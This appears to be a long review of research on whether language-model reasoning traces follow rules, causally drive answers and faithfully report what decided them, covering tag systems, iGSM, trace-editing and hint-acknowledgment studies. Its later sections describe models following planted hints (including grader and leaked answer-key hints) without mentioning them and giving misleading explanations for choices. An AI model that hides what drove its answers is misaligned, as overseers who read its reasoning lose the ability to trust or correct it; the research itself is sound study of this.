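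For Kempt and Lavie, symbolic reasoning includes understanding what the symbols mean, which Turing's clerk doesn't need. A model that correctly imitated every step of a written method, for any input, would be manipulating symbols in Turing's sense whether or not it understood them. Working from probabilities doesn't rule this out, since the program can always pick the most probable token. Whether a model meets Turing's standard depends on whether its imitation extends to cases it hasn't seen.

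### Carrying out a stated machine

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this by having models execute tag systems, which are simple machines that work on a queue of symbols. At each step, a 2-tag system reads the first symbol, appends the string that a rule assigns to that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. It halts when fewer than two remain.

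One of their examples starts with BAEEC and has these rules: A adds EDABC, B adds D, C adds EEEDD, D adds BC and E adds D. The first symbol is B, so the machine adds D to the end and deletes the first two symbols, which leaves EECD. Then E adds D, and deleting EE leaves CDD. Then C adds EEEDD, and the queue becomes DEEEDD. After 18 steps, only D is left. Every step is easy, but a single mistake usually ruins the rest. Tag systems can compute anything a Turing machine can.

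The prompt contains the rules, so the model has to interpret expressions in Newell and Simon's sense, which means carrying out a process that the text designates. It can't rely on memory because the rules are arbitrary. Wu and colleagues used 100 systems with five symbols each and asked for the queue after every step, up to 30 steps. They checked every queue. The table gives results for some of the models and their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

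| Model | Single steps correct (%) | Whole runs correct (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 | 94 | 92.0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 94.6 | 86 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4 | 82 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1 | 69 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2 | 45 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7 | 26 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 10 | 20.0 |
| o3-mini | 37.1 | 7 | 87.3 |

These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate the limits of current models. But this kind of failure was disappearing quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 10% of the runs without error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94%.

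Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.882, across twelve models, between the share of correct runs and the average score on three tests of mathematics and science. They take this as evidence that following rules is a basic ability behind general reasoning. But the twelve do not include o3-mini, which did very well on AIME and very badly on tag systems, or DeepSeek-V3, which had the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long trace. This may be because answers were limited to 16,384 tokens. A model that deliberates over every step could reach the limit before finishing, and its score would then depend more on how much it writes than on how well it follows rules.

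Wu and colleagues tested how far Gemini 2.5 Pro could get on ten systems, allowing up to 1,000 steps and about a million tokens. It made its first mistake at step 16 in the worst run and at step 683 in the best. They conclude that autoregressive models, which write each token based on the earlier ones, inevitably fail as the number of steps grows because they are statistical.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If 94% of 30-step runs are correct and every step carries the same risk of error, the chance *e* of an error at one step satisfies

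$$(1-e)^{30} = 0.94$$

which gives about one error in 485 steps. Half of all runs would then fail within about 340 steps, and roughly one in eight would survive all 1,000. Ten runs that fail between steps 16 and 683 are consistent with this. A patient person with a pencil would eventually make a mistake too, and nobody would conclude that the person didn't know the rule. The long runs therefore fit a model that has a general rule and occasionally slips.

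Another variation, in which Wu and colleagues changed the number of symbols the machine deletes at each step, gives more reason for doubt. Gemini's results were stable for numbers from 2 to 9, declined steadily from 10, and were close to zero beyond 15. A rule to delete the first *m* symbols should work for any *m*. Turing's clerk can't take in fifteen symbols at a glance either, but he would count them one at a time. The model could have written out such a count in its trace, so its failure suggests that it treated the deletion as a single act of recognition, which works only for short strings.

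### Changing the names

If operations depend only on form, renaming the symbols consistently should make no difference. If the example above used 1 to 5 in place of A to E, the starting queue would be 21553 and the rule for 2 would add 4, but the machine would still halt after 18 steps, with 4 in place of the final D.

Wu and colleagues ran their test with Roman letters, digits, Greek letters and special characters such as @ and #. Most models' scores varied with the character set, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highly on all four. The researchers infer that Gemini relies on underlying reasoning mechanisms rather than superficial statistical correlations.

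The result supports a narrower conclusion, because hardly any text would lead a model to expect @ after #. Gemini could handle unfamiliar symbols purely by form and still make mistakes with familiar ones when their usual associations suggest a different answer. A stricter test would give symbols meanings that conflict with their usual ones, such as telling the model that + means multiplication and then asking for 3 + 4. The model would answer 12 if it followed the stated rule and 7 if it relied on association. The other models' varying scores aren't clear evidence against rule-following either, because a vocabulary may contain "##" as a single token, and a model might have trouble with special characters only because tokenization obscures how many there are.

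### Checking a trace against its problem

In a tag system, the symbols mean nothing beyond their role in the rules. Traces about quantities in the world are harder to check because they are usually written in free prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every line of a trace.

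In one of their problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as its marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The problem also includes an irrelevant remark about walruses. It doesn't give the number of organs per manatee or per marsh, so the solver has to calculate both from their parts.

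A trace gives each quantity a one-letter name and computes it from earlier ones. A valid trace must use only names it has already defined, compute each quantity from the right inputs, get the arithmetic right, and end with the quantity in the question. Using the number of manatees instead of the number of glands in the sum above would make the trace invalid, even though both are 21 and give the same answer.

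Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations, at first using only valid traces. On new problems within that range, nearly every answer was right and nearly every trace was valid. The creators of iGSM estimate that it has over 90 trillion distinct solution patterns, not counting different numbers and names, so the network must have learned to recombine parts, which is the ability at issue in the argument about systematicity. As Fodor and Pylyshyn might point out, nothing in its architecture guaranteed that it would, but training was enough within the range it covered.

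The ability did not extend reliably to longer problems. Accuracy was 98.8% at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23. If the error rate per operation had stayed the same as at 15 operations, accuracy at 23 would have been about 98%. These errors therefore can't be occasional slips, as Gemini's errors on tag systems could be. The network had learned a procedure that became less reliable just beyond the lengths it was trained on, whereas the clerk's rules work at any length.

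On the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. Just over half of these invalid traces had no fault that a reader could find without checking the problem. Their names and sums were correct, but almost all of them computed some quantity from the wrong inputs. Most of the others could not be parsed. None was invalid because of an arithmetic error, but such an error would usually have made the answer wrong and so excluded the trace from this group.

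Judging by the counts, the rise to 31.6% seems to have a simpler explanation than a growing separation between answers and traces. The test used 4,096 problems at each length.

| Operations | Correct answer and valid trace | All other attempts | Correct answers among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 69 | 20 (29%) |
| 20 | 3,154 | 942 | 256 (27%) |
| 23 | 1,626 | 2,470 | 750 (30%) |

Among attempts that lacked a valid trace, a correct answer or both, a little under a third still ended in a correct answer, whatever the length of the problem. The number of such attempts changed with length. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky, since multiplying by zero hides earlier mistakes and answering 0 every time would score about 15%. In other cases, the wrong input may have had the same value as the right one, as with the manatees and the glands. The 31.6% figure therefore mainly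 reflects how often this network's traces go wrong on long problems, but anyone who takes a correct answer as a sign of a valid derivation will still be wrong nearly a third of the time at that length.

Puduppully and colleagues also question whether the network picks out what a problem requires. Its traces almost never included irrelevant quantities, which iGSM's creators had taken as evidence of planning, but the training traces didn't include them either. When the researchers instead trained a network on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of the traces it produced for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original network.

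In training, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain. The researchers took finished problems and asked about a different quantity, such as the salivary glands. The network sometimes still went on to compute the organs. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share containing unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant material it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails in this test. That conclusion is too strong, because more than 90% of the traces still contained no unnecessary steps, even though the network had not been trained on questions of this kind. It seems to have learned a mostly general method, along with a tendency to continue to the end of the chain.

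### Training on damaged traces

If a network uses its trace as a structured derivation, damaging the traces it learns from should make its answers less accurate. Puduppully and colleagues damaged traces either by shuffling the tokens of some of the opening sentences together into a single block or by replacing the entire trace with one from an unrelated problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

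| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

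With a tenth of the sentences shuffled, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, although none of the networks' own traces passed the check. Puduppully and colleagues take this as proof that a trace can be useful without being valid. It is, but a single shuffled sentence is enough to make an otherwise perfect derivation invalid. The shuffling also affected the first line, where it did the least harm. The first line of a valid trace has to be a number stated in the problem, because nothing else is available yet, so the network can read that number in the problem again. Later lines also repeat the number. In the manatee problem, the line that computes the number of manatees includes the 18.

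Accuracy fell sharply when the shuffling included lines that compute something. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the network answered 43.5% of the 20-operation problems correctly, about half as many as with valid traces. The tokens were the same, so their arrangement must have mattered, as one would expect if the network uses them as structured expressions. But at 15 operations this network still did far better than the one with no trace, so a trace can remain useful after a large part of it has become unreadable.

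Traces from other problems gave no benefit. Networks trained on them correctly answered about 82% of the problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for a network with no trace. Both kinds of network evidently solved the short problems in a single pass and failed on the long ones. The networks trained on swapped traces wrote out a trace before answering, but found the answer in some other way. Swapping in traces with the right number of operations made no difference, so the extra positions did not help as filler either.

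Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work that produced correct answers alongside meaningless traces, by Valmeekam and colleagues on planning routes through mazes and by Bhambri and colleagues on answering questions. The iGSM results add a comparison between kinds of damage to the trace. A network can learn to write a trace unrelated to its problem, but it does well on long problems only if most of the trace is a proper derivation.

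### Small networks and fallible people

All of these training experiments used small networks that learned only iGSM, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to the largest models. Model size and training data could make a large difference. Large models strongly tend to use words as people do, whereas the small networks had been trained on the word "manatee" only in these problems.

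In other ways, the small networks had an easier task. Their training traces were all valid and followed a fixed grammar, and nothing rewarded them for hiding anything. Large reasoning models often learn from rewards for the final answer alone. The tag-system results show that a large model can write a long, strictly valid sequence of steps, but the researchers had asked for that sequence and graded it as the answer. A model's steps may be less accurate when they are only working towards an answer and are not themselves requested or graded.

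People might fail these tests too. Many people accept the argument that if all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, then some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is believable, but it doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. If reasoning required complete independence from content, few people would qualify. Kempt and Lavie compare the reasoning of current models to fast thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick judgments based on experience. They find it odd to demand more of a model than of most people.

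But the comparison with people doesn't show that a model meets Turing's conditions, because Turing's clerk is an idealisation that ordinary people don't match either. People come closer to him when they write things down. Someone who accepts the argument about roses can rewrite it as "all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C", and the gap is then easier to see because the letters don't call up beliefs about flowers. This fits the 1986 proposal, in which writing supplies a formality that the mind lacks. A language model can do the same in its trace, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with different alphabets suggest that it would handle the letters well once it had written them. But it would first have to recognise that the argument needed rewriting, even though it sounds convincing in words.

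## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Writing an argument out with letters, or a sum with digits, helps a model only if its later steps use what it wrote. An answer can depend causally on a trace, meaning that changing the trace changes the answer, even if the trace isn't a faithful report of the model's computation. For example, if someone inserts a wrong number into a trace and the model uses it to get the answer, the answer depends on a step the model never computed. Conversely, a model that gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas within one forward pass might still write "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin", a true report of its computation that could be deleted without changing the answer.

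In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which a trace is faithful only if the answer also depends on it. They distinguish whether a single step matters from whether the conclusion depends on the reasoning as a whole. Most experiments change one step at a time, but a model's answer may stay the same when any single step is changed and still depend on the steps taken together.

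### Five ways to interfere with a trace

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes three lines: 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. An experimenter can interfere in several ways:

- Cut the trace short, for instance after the first line, and ask for the answer. If the model still gives 408, it did not need the other two lines.
- Insert an error, such as a line claiming that 24 is 20 + 3, and let the model continue from there.
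- Paraphrase a line, for instance as "four seventeens make sixty-eight". If the model then does worse, the original wording carried something besides its ordinary meaning.
- Resample, by running the model many times from just before a line and many times from just after it, and compare how often the runs end in 408.
- Replace an intermediate value, for instance by changing the 68 to 58. The experimenter also deletes everything after it, since the model could otherwise copy 408 from the last line.

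The last test is the most precise because we can calculate exactly what should follow from the altered digit. If 68 is changed to 58 and the model continues with 340 + 58 = 398, it has used the altered digit. But this doesn't show that it needed the written line, since a model that could have given 408 immediately may still use the number on the page. The test also doesn't show how the model originally got 68.

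If the model writes "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" and still answers 408, the altered line clearly had an effect, even though the answer didn't change. The correction also puts 68 back into the trace, so the answer may well depend on the corrected line.

An answer of 408 with no comment is the hardest to interpret. The model may have found the product without using the written lines. It may instead have redone the multiplication without mentioning it, which would hide the fact that it normally uses the line. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, and never mentions the change. They suggest that a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Silent corrections make that test unreliable, and they accept that an answer may still depend on a step the model has corrected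 this way.

The model may also have obtained the 68 from elsewhere. The question is still in the context, so the model could recompute the number, and a longer trace often states a result more than once. Even the edited line may preserve the 68, because the model predicted it at the equals sign, and changing only the next token leaves the cached vectors at that position unchanged.

Any other answer, such as 412, shows only that the edit disturbed the model.

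Networks hold information about their errors that their text doesn't show. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on internal vectors to separate correct traces from wrong ones. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used surface features of the text scored 0.59. The models' own confidence ratings differed little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors. But the classifier already scored 0.79 at the first step, when the models had had little chance to make a mistake, so it may have been partly detecting how hard the question was. The researchers could not use the signal to fix the errors, so its presence doesn't mean that a model will correct an error without writing the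 correction down.

### How much of the trace a model needs

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In a separate test, another model wrote an error into one sentence, and the original model continued the trace from there.

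The table gives a score for each test, which is roughly the chance that a cut or an error at a random point changes the answer.

| Task | Trace cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
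| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On algebra questions, the model's answer with its full written reasoning differed from its answer with none more than 60% of the time. The reasoning made little difference on the easiest questions.

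However, a trace can affect the answer without making it more accurate. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it after almost any change to the text. The scores for inserted errors are also somewhat inflated, because the model generated the rest of each trace with random sampling and would sometimes have reached a different answer even without an error.

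Multiple-choice questions also make it hard to check whether an answer follows from the error. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model correctly calculated 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the written reasoning left accuracy nearly unchanged on almost all the tasks, so this model's choice of words probably carried no hidden useful information. But the model dates from 2023 and wrote only four sentences, so the result is little evidence about models that have had extensive reinforcement learning on long traces.

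### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write long traces, and the answer is often available well before the trace ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its internal vectors up to a given point in the trace. They interrupted the trace and made the model answer. They also had another language model read the trace so far and report whether it had indicated an answer.

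On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the trace, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

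In one trace about the phrase "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence since before the first word.

Boppana and colleagues call such traces performative, but text written after the probe becomes confident can still be useful. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer. Most of the extra text was still unnecessary on MMLU, where stopping DeepSeek-R1 whenever the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

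Traces sometimes reconsider, backtrack or announce a realisation. These moments occurred about half as often per step in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in other traces. Boppana and colleagues infer that the moments reflect genuine uncertainty when they appear. But they were still fairly common in the confident traces, so a "wait" in the text is weak evidence that the answer was in doubt. Boppana and colleagues also found that such moments did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe.

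### Changing a number and following it through

None of these multiple-choice tests could show whether a model calculates with a particular number it has written. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* tests this directly. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out long multiplication. Without the written steps, it did poorly on three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. They then took 9,999 written solutions to four-digit problems, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish.

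In one case, researchers changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471, which follows from the altered carry, instead of the correct 59451. In 7,383 cases, or 74%, the final answer was exactly what the change should have produced.

Nearly half of the failures involved a shortcut. In 7967 × 1000, the model should multiply each digit by 1 and keep track of the carries. Changing a carry from 0 to 9 changed the next written digit accordingly, but not the product. The model had learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1, so it wrote out the carries without using them.

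The 74% is a rough measure of how much the answer depends on the written steps. In 767 of the failures, the model added its partial products incorrectly but may well have used the altered number. However, some of the edits changed the final result near the end of the trace, where the model only had to copy it. The model had also learned only this written procedure for such problems, whereas a general model has other ways to find an answer.

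Models trained on traces without the words around the numbers, such as "carry" and "digit", did about as well as those trained on full traces, although a person could hardly follow the remaining text.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on general-purpose models of seven to nine billion parameters. They took traces that had led to correct answers, altered a step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On school mathematics (GSM8K), they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as one that ruled out the correct option. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

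| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written steps as the task gets harder for it. Gemma's results fit this well, but accuracy alone doesn't predict how often the inserted error leads to a wrong answer. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard are right about equally often, yet the error led to a wrong answer 12% of the time for Llama and 41% for Gemma. All three models recovered well on GSM8K, however good they were at it, perhaps because each step is simple and the model can easily redo it from numbers in the question.

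The low rates for the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, may have another explanation. The altered steps came from the text it writes after its reasoning section. If the reasoning section stayed in the context, it probably already contained the right answer.

Jia and Mu also put false statements into GSM8K traces and changed numbers in some of the harder tasks, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit. Of the variation that their statistical model explains, they attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But on one hard task, multi-step arithmetic, changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, and false statements 18.6%. The kind of edit evidently matters a great deal when the edit affects a value that the next step needs, as one would expect if the model uses its written numbers as variables.

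When the answer stayed right, the researchers used another language model to judge whether the tested model had corrected the error openly or passed over it silently. The share classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. Two human annotators agreed far better. They also found that automatic scoring had marked some right answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, they put the rate of spreading errors there at 24% instead of 44%, compared with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The tasks still differ, but by less than the table suggests.

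Jia and Mu also write that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, which their test can't establish. If the model reads 17 × 4 = 58 and continues with 340 + 68 = 408, it has ignored one line, but its answer may still depend on the new 68 it wrote.

### Steps that look important

A person who reads a trace naturally looks for the steps on which the answer turned. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well language models can pick these out from the text. They measured the importance of a step by resampling. If *s* is the text before the step and *a* is the step itself, its advantage is

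$$A(s,a) = P(\text{same final answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid s)$$

The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

While solving one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which had no effect on the chance of reaching its eventual answer. Later it wrote a similar-looking sentence, saying the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign.

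In the traces of a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Language models asked to find these steps did poorly, and larger ones did only somewhat better. Du and colleagues then trained models on the measured values. Of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, about as many as measurement noise allows. In traces with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72%. Wrong traces may be easier to judge because they often end with an answer that doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

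Resampling measures how much writing a step changes the model's chance of reaching the answer, while replacing a value tests whether the answer depends on that value. In the multiplication example, a competent model will write 17 × 4 = 68 nearly every time, so its chance of reaching 408 is the same just before that line as just after it. The line therefore has zero advantage, even if changing the 68 would change the answer. A step has a large advantage only if the model might easily have written something else. Du and colleagues likewise find that a step in evaluating a logical formula can be necessary and still have no advantage.

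This helps explain a result in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also measures importance by resampling. Sentences that make a plan or deal with uncertainty scored higher than sentences that carry out a calculation or recall a fact. The calculations may be just as necessary, but the model was less likely to write something else in their place.

Du and colleagues overlook their own distinction when they discuss why larger models and longer thinking improve results. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was allowed to think at length, the share of traces likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But that probability takes into account the steps the model has yet to write. Turing's clerk would be certain to get 17 × 24 right before he started and would still need paper to work it out, and a model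 that is likely to answer correctly may likewise still need its written steps.

### Reasoning that someone else inserted

When a question is factual, a model can repair an error inserted into its reasoning by working out the right answer again. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead asked three reasoning models for lists based on opinion. One question asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models nearly always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted into the model's trace a reason to leave him out. The extreme reason was that the model hated humans and Einstein was human, while the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The study used 50 such questions, with 100 attempts per model in each condition.

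When the model left the item out, the researchers asked it why. The table gives the percentage of lists that included the expected item and the percentage of explanations that acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Model | Included, no insertion | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Acknowledged, extreme | Acknowledged, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
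| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The lists clearly depended on the trace. But the inserted sentence was an instruction, which is easier to follow than an intermediate result is to use in a calculation, so the experiment doesn't show that such models depend equally on their own reasoning. The model attributed the omission to the user's wishes when the researchers put the same sentence in the user's message, but treated the decision as its own when they put it in the trace.

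In their later explanations, the models usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of fields, instead of the inserted one. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. Only the explanation was misleading, though, since the reason for the omission was written plainly in the trace. When hints are placed in the question, their influence is often missing from the trace itself.

### Where one pass is not enough

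*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what earlier steps found. Such a search can need more steps than the fixed depth of a forward pass allows, so the written trace should matter a great deal when one pass isn't enough, and little otherwise.

Studies broadly agree that answers depend more on the trace when the task is harder or the model is smaller. Lanham and colleagues had models add between two and sixteen numbers, with and without a trace. The trace changed the answer more often when there were more numbers, and less often in larger models. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, it also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters depended less on the trace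 in most tasks, but they gained little or nothing from it. Dependence therefore seems to be greatest in models that can use written steps but cannot yet do without them. Similarly, a probe used by Boppana and colleagues could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers almost from the start, but began near chance for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

Difficulty is a poor stand-in for the number of serial steps, however. Among the MMLU subjects that Jia and Mu tested on Gemma, inserted errors spread most often in "global facts", at 53.7%, and least often in high-school psychology, at 7.5%. Questions about global facts require knowledge rather than a long chain of steps, so the model probably followed the false statements because it was unsure of the facts. Even the arithmetic tasks could in principle be done in one pass, since circuits of fixed depth can add many numbers and multiply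 long ones, but training hasn't taught these models to do so.

The puzzle of five cups and a thousand swaps would make a better test, but only with the right intervention. If an experimenter altered only the arrangement that the model wrote after the 500th swap, the model could recover the correct one by applying a single swap to the arrangement after the 499th, which is still on the page. It could do this every time without mentioning the error, even though it cannot redo 500 swaps in one pass and could never have solved the puzzle without its trace. To measure how much the answer depends on the trace, the experimenter would have to alter all the earlier arrangements consistently, or delete them, and then compare short lists of swaps with long ones.

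## Whether the written steps report what decided the answer

Even when an answer depends on every written step, the steps may leave out something that helped decide it. Suppose a multiple-choice question in physics comes with a note that a professor favours option C, and the model picks C because of the note. Its trace can misreport this in three ways:

- It can omit a factor that mattered, by arguing for C from physics and never mentioning the professor.
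- It can state a reason that played no part, for instance that a check of the units ruled out option B, when the model would have picked C whatever the units were.
- It can give a sound derivation of C although another computation produced the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by its own method and then described carrying the 1.

A logically valid trace can be unfaithful in any of these ways, so Nwadike and colleagues propose evaluating faithfulness and validity separately. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, if the model makes a mistake, writes it down and bases its answer on it.

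Knowing that the model had its answer before it wrote the steps also doesn't settle whether the steps report what decided the answer. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc and point out that it can still be faithful. One example is the model described earlier, which finds Austin in one pass and then writes down the route it actually took.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

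Omissions are the easiest failure to test for, because an experimenter can add a factor to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them.

The experimenter asks a question without a hint and records the answer, then repeats the question in a second prompt with a hint that points to a different, wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced the answer and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The acknowledgment rate is calculated only from the answers that switched, so if 30 of 100 answers switch and 12 of those 30 traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%.

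Chen and colleagues ran the test in 2025 with six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In March 2026, Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models with public weights, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the results for five of the hints.

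| Hint in the prompt | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by the single judge (%) | Acknowledged, by word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
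| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The single judge's overall rate was 69.7%, and the other method's was 82.6%. For the hint that cites a professor, the two rates differ by more than forty points. A model may mention the professor in its trace, write that it will check his view independently, and then argue for his option on other grounds. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a judge checking whether the argument relies on the professor may not. Both readings are defensible, so a rate from a hint test is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter accepted as a mention.

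The single judge's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge applied a broader criterion. Because the rate depends so much on the choice of hints and judging criterion, neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

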